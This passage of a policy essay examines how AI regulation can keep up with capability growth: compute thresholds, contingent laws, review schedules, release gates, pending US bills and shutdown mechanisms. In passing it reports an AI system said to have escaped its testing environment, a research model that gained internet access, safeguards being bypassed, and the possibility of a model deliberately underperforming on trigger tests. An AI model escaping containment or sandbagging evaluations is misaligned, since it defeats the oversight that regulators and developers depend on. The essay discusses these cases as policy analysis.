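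The same threshold leaves out some models that are more capable than those it covers. OpenAI's o3-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, yet it scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science, while the original GPT-4 scored under 40% on such questions. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests in January 2025. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same formula its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

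Better algorithms and training data explain part of this. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation each time someone uses it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that this extra computation has produced new kinds of ability, and a training compute threshold doesn't count it.

### Which way should the threshold move?

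Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which captures every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. Epoch AI's projection partly supports this, since in its median scenario 11 notable models a year are that close to the largest run in 2030. But the number ranges from 3 to 56 across scenarios, so a relative threshold keeps the workload steady only if the number of companies that can afford the largest runs stays fairly steady.

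In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had grown at that rate since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would have reached about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by August 2026.

If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall rather than rise. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in August 2026 could use about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. The thresholds suited to the two aims would by then be about 170 times apart, so no single number could serve both.

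Article 51 of the AI Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" as algorithms and hardware improve, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because more developers can pass it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would help to decide whether to raise or lower it. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one.

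A relative threshold has its own faults. If one company trained a model with ten times the compute of any other, all its rivals' models could suddenly fall below the threshold without becoming any safer. Developers also keep the size of their training runs secret, so a company might not know whether its own model was covered. The relative threshold is a sensible way to decide which models a small team should examine first, but a poor way to decide which are dangerous.

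California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first report and lists later deadlines up to 2039.

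Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions by rule, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a bill adopting a January 2027 recommendation followed the same calendar as SB 53, it would take effect in January 2028. At Epoch AI's rate, the largest training run would have grown another 4.6-fold by then. The yearly report ensures that somebody looks at the definitions, but most of the delay comes after the report.

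### Laws that wait for a trigger

Legislators can also write several sets of rules at once, each taking effect only under certain conditions. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, calls for such *contingent laws*. A law might raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI causes mounting job losses, or improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grows. The commentary also suggests sliding scales and hard triggers. A sliding scale could tighten limits on who may use medical research models as those models become more powerful. A hard trigger could ban developers from training models on data about human behavioural weaknesses once models reach a set score on a benchmark.

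Some AI companies have made similar pledges, called *if-then commitments*, to have a particular safeguard in place if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Skladany considers these promising but insufficient, because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough. A contingent law could fix all three problems, but it would still need an agreed way to tell whether its condition has been met.

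A 1970 US statute on unemployment benefits is a contingent law. It gives workers in a state extra weeks of benefits when the unemployment rate among insured workers is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average over the same period in the previous two years. Unemployment stayed high for so long after the 2008 financial crisis that, by late 2010, it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years. The extra benefits were about to stop in many states while people still needed them, so Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. The 120% test measured the change in unemployment when the level mattered, and a relative compute threshold has the same flaw.

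Skladany's version would be harder to operate, because someone would have to decide whether AI or an ordinary recession had caused the job losses. People on both sides would also have strong reasons to dispute the figures once the trigger was about to raise taxes.

### Automatic or discretionary?

Many existing laws allow for their own revision but don't require it. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, checked eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria for adaptability. About three-quarters of them require some data collection on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Six qualify their reviews with phrases such as "where appropriate". In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs as a ground for changing the law, but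 provides only that the Commission "may" propose a change.

Schrepel proposes writing laws so that machine-readable data is collected continuously and several bodies can start a review. A national authority might start one after seeing local harm, a technical body after measuring a jump in AI ability, or a civil society group after documenting bias. In The Regulatory Review, Schrepel adds that a set number of incidents, or a set compliance cost for small companies, should force a revision.

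The diagnosis is mostly right but overstates one point. Schrepel writes that the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list but not remove them. However, Article 7(3) of the Act lets it remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The Act also has a partial version of plural triggers. Under Article 51, which Prighter reproduces, the scientific panel can issue an alert that leads the Commission to consider designating a model as posing systemic risk. The panel can't make the Commission act on the alert, and the alert concerns one model, not the rule.

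Fixed thresholds for revision would create new problems. Reported incidents rise when more people use AI or when reporting improves, even if each system becomes safer. Companies that dislike a rule could report high compliance costs to reopen it. If many bodies could start a review, the regulator might spend its time on reviews instead of enforcement.

Kolt and colleagues see more value in discretion. They observe that the main AI governance frameworks do not specify what information would lead to a change, but argue that this is not necessarily a defect. Rules that try to anticipate every possibility will miss some, because complex systems can develop new properties suddenly. An open-ended standard lets a regulator respond to a danger that no listed trigger covers.

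The disagreement is about whether regulators are more likely to fail because they did not foresee a danger or because they foresaw it and did not act. The compute threshold is an example of the second. The people involved knew that training runs would grow, and the Act required the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, but it has not done so. Automatic adjustment suits predictable changes like this one, while discretion suits surprises, provided that someone has a duty to decide by a set date.

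### How much evidence a trigger should need

Kolt and colleagues also argue that regulators should act on weaker evidence when a risk can spread quickly. If interim results from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, reveal a dangerous ability, a regulator might tighten safety standards without waiting for the final results. Drawing on work about pandemics, they reason that a fast-growing hazard can more than double during a six-month wait for better evidence, whereas six more months of extra safeguards add about the same burden as the first six.

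This argument depends on the hazard growing that way. Kolt and colleagues say that regulators should first ask how closely an AI system is connected to other systems and whether a failure could cascade. Waiting does little harm when a tool works in a closed environment. They also leave how to set such thresholds in practice to later work. Acting on early evidence will cause more false alarms. A trigger could limit the damage from false alarms by starting with measures that are easy to undo, such as an inspection or a temporary filter, and imposing lasting duties only after results are confirmed.

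### Triggers set on forecasts

Companies need time to comply, so a trigger that fires when models reach a dangerous level of ability fires too late. One answer is to set the trigger lower. If compliance takes time L and the measured ability doubles every d, the trigger has to be at the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). With a year to comply and a doubling time of 131 days, the trigger has to be at about one-seventh of the dangerous level.

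A lower trigger relies on a forecast of how fast the time horizon will grow. METR's interval for its doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Companies would finish complying about two months too late if the doubling time were 107 days, and almost three months early if it were 161. Legislators can allow for errors of that size by lowering the trigger a little further, but the method fails when AI ability jumps.

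Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, made such a jump. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2% of them. In December 2024, about six weeks after the benchmark's publication, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25%. A trigger set at 10% to give a year's warning would have given no warning at all.

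Professional forecasters have made similar errors. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

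Forecasts over much shorter periods have failed too. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 and put the chance of exceeding about 40 hours at only one in five. That forecast already allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. The following month, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra raised the best guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

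Forecasters have also overestimated AI, mostly by expecting people to adopt it sooner than they did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. A rule triggered by forecasts of AI's ability is therefore likely to take effect too late, while one triggered by forecasts of job losses might take effect years too early. It may be safer to treat forecasts as a reason to write duties and train inspectors than as the condition that brings the duties into force.

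### When the measure stops working

A trigger also fails if models score too close to the top of the test it relies on. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. This left its time horizon so uncertain that nobody could have shown whether it had passed a trigger set at 24 hours. A regulator would have to replace its tests regularly, and each replacement would let companies argue that the new test was stricter than the one in the law.

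People may also game the measure once money depends on it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on the test that triggers a duty, or split a product into several models that each stay below a compute threshold. Outsiders would have trouble checking for this. When developers do not disclose enough to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI can estimate it from benchmark scores, but in its own checks the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. To enforce a threshold, a regulator needs access to the developer's records.

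### What happened to planned reviews

Since 1978, American presidents of both parties have told agencies to review their old rules, with little result. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that had made such reviews routine. A programme counted only if it included an advance commitment to re-examine an existing policy and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

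McCray and colleagues assembled 32 federal initiatives, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They first checked whether anyone had carried out each initiative and changed anything substantial, and more than half failed. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any had led to a review. In some other cases, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of what its rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no rule that it had changed as a result.

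Five of the 32 passed: air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal and may have missed others, and some reviews may have happened even though nobody could confirm them. Still, the results suggest that a review clause by itself is worth little.

The best of the five was the programme for particulate matter, or soot. Congress paid for ten years of research aimed at the coming reviews of the standard. Officials first limited all suspended particles because they were worried about visible smoke. As studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, officials switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. AI regulators may also have to replace their measure if training compute becomes a poor guide to danger.

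Aviation safety adapts to events. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. It can't change any rule itself, but by the time of the survey it had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them. Congress made the board independent after a public controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight, in which the aviation regulator and others were accused of resisting the board's advice. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule.

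### The air quality schedule

Air quality is also the best test of whether reviews happen on time. Congress ordered the EPA to review its standards for six pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that the agency had finished one review by the first deadline. It finished two others four years late and expected to complete the remaining three in 1989. GAO blamed long internal and external reviews, turnover among senior officials, and managers who waited for new studies.

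The agency has not caught up since. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reports that reviews of five of the six pollutants were overdue in April 2026.

| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 |

The EPA has reviewed the carbon monoxide standard three times since setting it in 1971. A review every five years from 1980 would have produced ten by 2025. Late reviews can still matter a great deal. The limit for lead in the air stayed at its 1978 level for 30 years, until the EPA cut it to a tenth of that level in a court-ordered review. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer cycle might be adequate, given the pace of the science. That is a reasonable defence of slower reviews for air pollution, but it would not work for AI.

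Environmental groups used to sue when the EPA missed a deadline, and several reviews began only because a court ordered them. Jenner & Block reports that nobody was suing over the five overdue reviews, because the groups feared that the current administration would use a review to weaken the standards. A review schedule lapses when nobody wants the review enough to enforce it, as happens when both the agency and its critics prefer the old rule to the likely new one.

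A completed review doesn't guarantee a timely effect either. In February 2024 the EPA lowered its limit for fine soot, and it estimated that year that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths a year. The agency had two years to identify the areas that exceeded the limit. A court found in July 2026 that it had missed that deadline, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*. After the change of president, the agency had also stopped defending the limit and asked another court to strike it down.

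Such lateness is normal under the Clean Air Act. GAO (2005) counted 338 requirements with past deadlines in three parts of the 1990 amendments. The EPA had completed 256 of them late, 94 of those by more than two years.

### Why agencies and companies resist

Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Agencies also worry that frequent changes make them look weak, and that companies will not take a rule seriously if it may soon disappear. None of the five successful programmes was the agency's own idea. In the clearest cases, Congress imposed the reviews or the independent investigators.

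McCray and colleagues suspect that most companies would rather keep a bad rule than plan around a changing one, even though companies often complain that rules are out of date. Skladany argues instead that contingent laws give AI companies more certainty, because they can read in advance what each development will lead to. Both can be right about different rules. Companies can use an index or a published trigger to calculate their future duties, at least roughly, whereas with a discretionary review they know only that the rules may change.

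Advance notice makes an adaptive rule easier to plan around, but it also restores some of the delay. Suppose a regulator sets a compute threshold at a tenth of the largest training run and announces it a year before it applies. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold in that year, the threshold will be about a forty-sixth of the largest run when it takes effect and will capture many more models than intended. The regulator could allow for this by setting next year's threshold at 46% of this year's largest run, but would again be relying on a forecast. If growth stalled, the threshold would exclude every model trained with less than 46% of the largest run's compute.

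## Should the technology wait for the regulator?

People who test bathwater by hand before getting in may have to wait longer if the taps respond slowly, but they don't get scalded. A *release gate* applies the same precaution to AI by barring a developer from taking the next step, such as releasing a model, until someone has checked it. Delegation and adaptive rules are meant to speed up the regulator, whereas a gate makes the developer wait.

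Politicians and companies have resisted this remedy more than the others. Emborg wrote in Verfassungsblog in 2023 that critics often call slowing the technology impossible or strategically unwise, and that AI companies encouraged this view when they lobbied over the EU AI Act. In March of that year, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. By late 2026, several members of Congress had written gates into bills.

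### What happens during a review

Without a gate, a hazard that grows at rate p is e^(pT) times as large after a delay of T. A gate keeps each new model from the public until the regulator has decided, so a slow review delays new releases but doesn't let the hazard from them build up in the meantime, though use of older models can still spread.

How much a review slows progress depends on which step has to wait for it. Suppose a company finishes a new generation of models every six months and each review takes three months. If only the release has to wait, the company can work on the next generation during the review. The public gets every model three months late, but new ones still arrive every six months. If training the next generation has to wait too, models arrive every nine months. Progress then slows by a third, and a doubling time of 4.3 months becomes about 6.5 months.

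Requiring a review before release delays public access to a new AI model, but it doesn't stop the company from developing better ones internally. At the recent rate of progress, the length of task that the company's best unreleased model can complete would grow by about 62% during a three-month review.

Like the hazardous waste hammers, a gate gives companies a reason to want the regulator to finish, but only if the gate stays shut when the regulator does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework in which CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up.

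### What a gate does not control

A company's most capable models are usually the ones it has not released. Its staff can use them for months, including to build their successors. In September, ARI and its co-signatories asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, was milder. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their decisions about internal use, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

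Even a gate on internal use comes too late to stop some accidents, because testing a model requires running it. In a July press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Congresswoman Erin Houchin said one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Preventing such escapes takes secure test facilities and close monitoring.

A government can't recall copies of published weights, so the check on an open model has to come before publication, when a refusal can still make a difference. Because the best open models trail the frontier by a year or less, a gate on a closed model gains only about that much time before open models catch up.

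A national approval requirement also can't stop a developer in another country from releasing a model there. It can keep that model out of domestic shops and offices, but an attacker abroad can use it without the regulator's approval.

Approval is also based on the model as it was when assessed. Users may later connect the model to new tools, give it more computation for each answer, or find a way around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 shortly before the June export controls. An approval system therefore needs monitoring after release and the power to withdraw approval.

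### The bills before Congress

American proposals to require approval before AI systems go to market predate this year's incidents. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have kept advanced AI out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met federal safety criteria. The Department of Energy would have tested the models, in part by trying to make them misbehave.

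President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is weaker. It asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the negotiations, which was based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let developers challenge a blocking decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled who would test the models or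 how much power the government would have.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy went further with the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a full discussion draft on 2 December. Between those dates, Kornbluh wrote that the government would assign testers to check models before release or "broad internal use". According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

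| Proposal | What has to wait | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Commercial deployment | A Department of Energy programme, with outside testers | The law itself, until the model meets the criteria |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Release of models that the government blocks | Not settled in September | The government, subject to challenge in court |
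| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Every release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | The licensing authority |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Release of models that the government blocks | Independent verifiers | The government |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Internal and external deployment | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act could also slow development itself. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

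In control terms, such a limit lowers p. A simple response with a two-year delay can control a hazard only if it takes at least about 17 months to double, so the limit would have to cut growth to about a quarter of its recent pace. The limit would be hard to enforce because METR can no longer measure the longest time horizons reliably. Officials could check computing power more easily, but better algorithms would let capabilities grow even if computing power did not.

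The draft would also delay most of its own measures by 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. At the recent rate, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about 18-fold during that delay. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the emergency authority as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until the evaluators start work, officials would have to recognise such a danger from whatever evidence they already had.

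### A ban and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop some development altogether. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far surpasses humans, along with any system that has one of several listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill's definition covers systems already in use.

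To give warning, any listed precursor has to appear before superintelligence does, and nobody knows how long before. A list that includes only abilities no current system has may leave too little time to act, while a broader list makes existing products illegal. Supporters of a ban could reasonably prefer the broader list for a hazard that grows this fast, but legislators might then postpone the ban, as they postponed much milder duties in Colorado and the EU.

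Bans are also slow to correct. An agency that refuses approval can reverse its decision when a developer adds a safeguard, but lifting a statutory ban takes another statute unless the first one includes a way to end it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would interfere less with existing products, but lawmakers would have to define when AI's help with research becomes self-improvement. The SAFE AI Act leaves that definition to an agency, which could revise it.

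A court could act without a new statute. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

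Courts can grant temporary orders within weeks, which is faster than almost any legislature. But a judge would first have to accept that a general consumer law covers a feared harm that has not yet happened, and would then need a workable definition of "most advanced". An order would bind only the companies in the case. The judge would also have to decide when development could resume, without the technical staff an agency could build up.

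### Halting within 35 seconds

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop much faster than that. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 18 August, it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

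*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what changed after the September pause. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, a stage that most public proposals leave out, and another before release.

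The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude the time taken to notice a problem and decide to stop, which may be far longer. If a monitor raises an alarm after 30 minutes and a manager takes another ten to respond, stopping the job takes more than 40 minutes. Halting a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done on other computers or stop a copy that has left the company's systems.

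The September pause is weak evidence about how companies would behave in a harder case. It lasted 11 days, and the length of task that the best models can complete normally grows by about 6% in that time. A company might be less willing to stop for six months while its rivals continued. OpenAI also chose when to stop and resume, and outsiders could not extend the pause.

The system could still help a regulator, since a public order could use the same mechanism. Kornbluh describes a proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would make the biggest companies maintain a reliable way to shut down their most capable models. An expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned proposes that laboratories prove their shutdown mechanism works and that California have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. With such powers in place, most of the remaining delay would come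 from noticing the danger and deciding to act.

### When waiting pays

A review is worth its cost if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it postpones. Suppose a model has a probability q of causing an irreversible harm H, and testing catches such a model with probability s. If the delay costs B, the wait pays when

q × s × H > B.

With q at 1% and s at 50%, the harm has to be more than 200 times the cost of the delay. If the tests catch only one dangerous model in 20, it has to be 2,000 times. A gate with useless tests has no value however great the danger, unless other evidence arrives during the wait. (False alarms raise the cost further, because the tests will also hold back some safe models.)

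The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a more detailed version of this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may cause serious damage, and industries that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as the evidence becomes more reassuring.

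Bayes' rule shows how waiting can reassure. If the technology is dangerous with probability m, and a danger would reveal itself at rate λ, the probability after a time t without trouble is

m e^(−λt) / (m e^(−λt) + 1 − m).

With λ at 0.5 a year, a starting probability of 20% falls to about 8% after two uneventful years and 2% after five. These numbers are illustrative. If a danger would stay hidden until people used the technology widely, λ would be close to zero during the wait, and officials would learn very little from it.

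Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a technology's possible damage is large and rises in proportion to its productivity, faster growth in that productivity makes slower adoption optimal. Faster growth raises the future benefits, but it also raises the damage in industries that can't switch back. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of that damage. Taxing every industry at the same rate helps but generally doesn't fix the problem, because some uses are more dangerous than others.

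In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a different problem, in which a developer learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while working on it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed result however that learning unfolds. That policy leaves development untaxed up to a hard limit and then stops it.

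Below the limit, the developer can still respond to what it learns, including by giving up a bad project. The limit protects against a developer who keeps receiving slightly encouraging news and so never stops, even though the public may be doing very badly. If the regulator also learns, the best limit changes with what the regulator knows.

The two models support different parts of a gate. Acemoglu and Lensman give a reason to expand use gradually, starting with the least dangerous uses. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a reason to leave early research alone and put a firm check later. Neither model shows where the limit for AI should be, because that depends on how large the possible harm is and how much testing can reveal, and people disagree about both.

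### Modelling the push for a pause

In 2026 a research team built a *system dynamics* model, a set of quantities and the flows between them that a computer can simulate, of how political pressure might lead to limits on AI. In the model, AI capabilities speed up their own growth. They also cause present harms and fears about the future, which turn into public grievance and then into regulation that restrains capabilities. Activists speed up the last steps, which companies with money at stake obstruct.

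The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means AI as general as human intelligence, and many of the model's assumptions break down at that point. The model represents incidents as a smooth average rate, although real ones are sudden and irregular. The team also revised the model whenever its results seemed implausible to them, and did not test how much the results depend on its settings. They value the diagram more than the output. The simulations therefore aren't independent evidence that a pause would work.

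A smaller model gives a clearer result. It has a growing capacity and a limiter that responds to the gap between them. Its behaviour matches two equations, in which C is the capacity, L the limiter, a the growth rate and r the strength of the response:

C′ = a(C − L) and L′ = r(C − L).

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − r. If r is smaller than a, the gap and the capacity grow exponentially. If r equals a, the gap stays constant and the capacity grows linearly. If r is larger than a, the gap closes and the capacity levels off.

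The response in these equations is immediate. If the limiter instead responds to the gap as it was a time T ago, the gap G follows

G′(t) = aG(t) − rG(t − T),

which is the equation for a late regulator, with a in place of p and r in place of k. A response stronger than the growth is then no longer enough, because aT must also be below 1. This matters for one of the team's suggestions, that public overreaction or bold political leadership could make up for pressure lost along the way. Stronger reactions raise r, but after a long delay they may produce wide swings. The team's other main suggestion, to shorten or skip the steps between an incident and the response, lowers T and avoids this problem.

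### Queues and tests

The most practical objection to a gate is that it will delay everyone. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington".

A small increase in review time can greatly lengthen the wait for a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each finished a model every seven weeks, as OpenAI recently has, one would arrive every 1.4 weeks on average. If a single team reviewed them one at a time, averaging a week each, the standard queueing formula for random submission times and varying review lengths gives an average of 3.5 weeks from submission to decision. If reviews averaged 1.3 weeks, that would rise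 to 18 weeks, and above 1.4 weeks the queue would keep growing.

But a second team would cut those 18 weeks to less than two. Such a queue is mostly a staffing problem, and hiring staff costs much less than delaying a leading model. Congress did this for drugs in 1992, when it let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office later found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Fees do make an agency partly dependent on the companies it reviews.

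More staff will not help if nobody knows what to test. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests do not exist yet and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It concludes that government should license private verifiers to develop the science. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are so few laboratories, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

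Weak tests are a good reason to keep reviews short and treat approval as provisional. Review is still useful, because a test can reveal a specific danger even if no test can establish safety. For example, a reviewer who finds that a model will help design a pathogen can hold it back without a complete theory of AI risk.

### Who can afford to wait

A large company can pay for lawyers, testers and months without sales more easily than a start-up can, so requiring approval before release may protect the companies that already lead. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by covering only the most capable models and charging small developers less. The FDA, for example, can waive its fee for a small company's first drug application. Small developers should still have to test their models, though, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

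Incumbents may also try to weaken the gate. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill would make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it applied only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would in effect have left the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the backlash.

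This episode suggests that lawmakers should worry at least as much about a company's influence over the standard for refusing approval as about the cost of compliance. Developers who help write that standard have an interest in making it easy to meet and hard for regulators to use against them.

### Rival countries

A government that makes its own developers wait may give an advantage to countries that don't. Each country would then prefer the others to wait first, even if all of them would be better off waiting together. International agreement looks far off. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

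The objection is strongest against a long pause in development, because each month of pause gives up a month of the lead. It is weaker against a three-month review before release, because research continues during the review and the government can use the unreleased model for defence. Delaying release can also slow rivals, because they can't use customer accounts to copy a model that isn't on sale. Kornbluh writes that Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models.

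China also requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, although officials are largely concerned with political content. Systems that companies use only internally are exempt, as in most American proposals. China's developers have stayed close to the frontier despite these rules, so a check before release need not ruin a country's AI industry. It is less certain that they would keep up under a stricter check aimed at dangerous abilities.

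### Treatments that arrive late

Delay can also cause the kind of irreversible harm that review is meant to prevent. If a model would help researchers find a treatment sooner, people who would otherwise have lived may die during the review.

In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American regulators were causing such deaths by approving drugs more slowly than Britain did. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug that British doctors could already prescribe, might save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Similar drugs without that defect did save many lives once American doctors could use them after heart attacks. Wardell was right that people died because of the delay, though the regulators were also right that practolol needed more study.

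AI developers can make the wait less harmful by giving hospitals and laboratories access to a model before its general release. Anthropic did something similar when it offered Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners, and American regulators let some people with AIDS take experimental drugs before approval. Limited access also produces evidence that a closed test cannot, as long as users report problems and the developer can withdraw the model. It suits medical research particularly well, because a few hundred institutions could do much of the work. A tool for family doctors would need far more users, so a delay would be harder to avoid.
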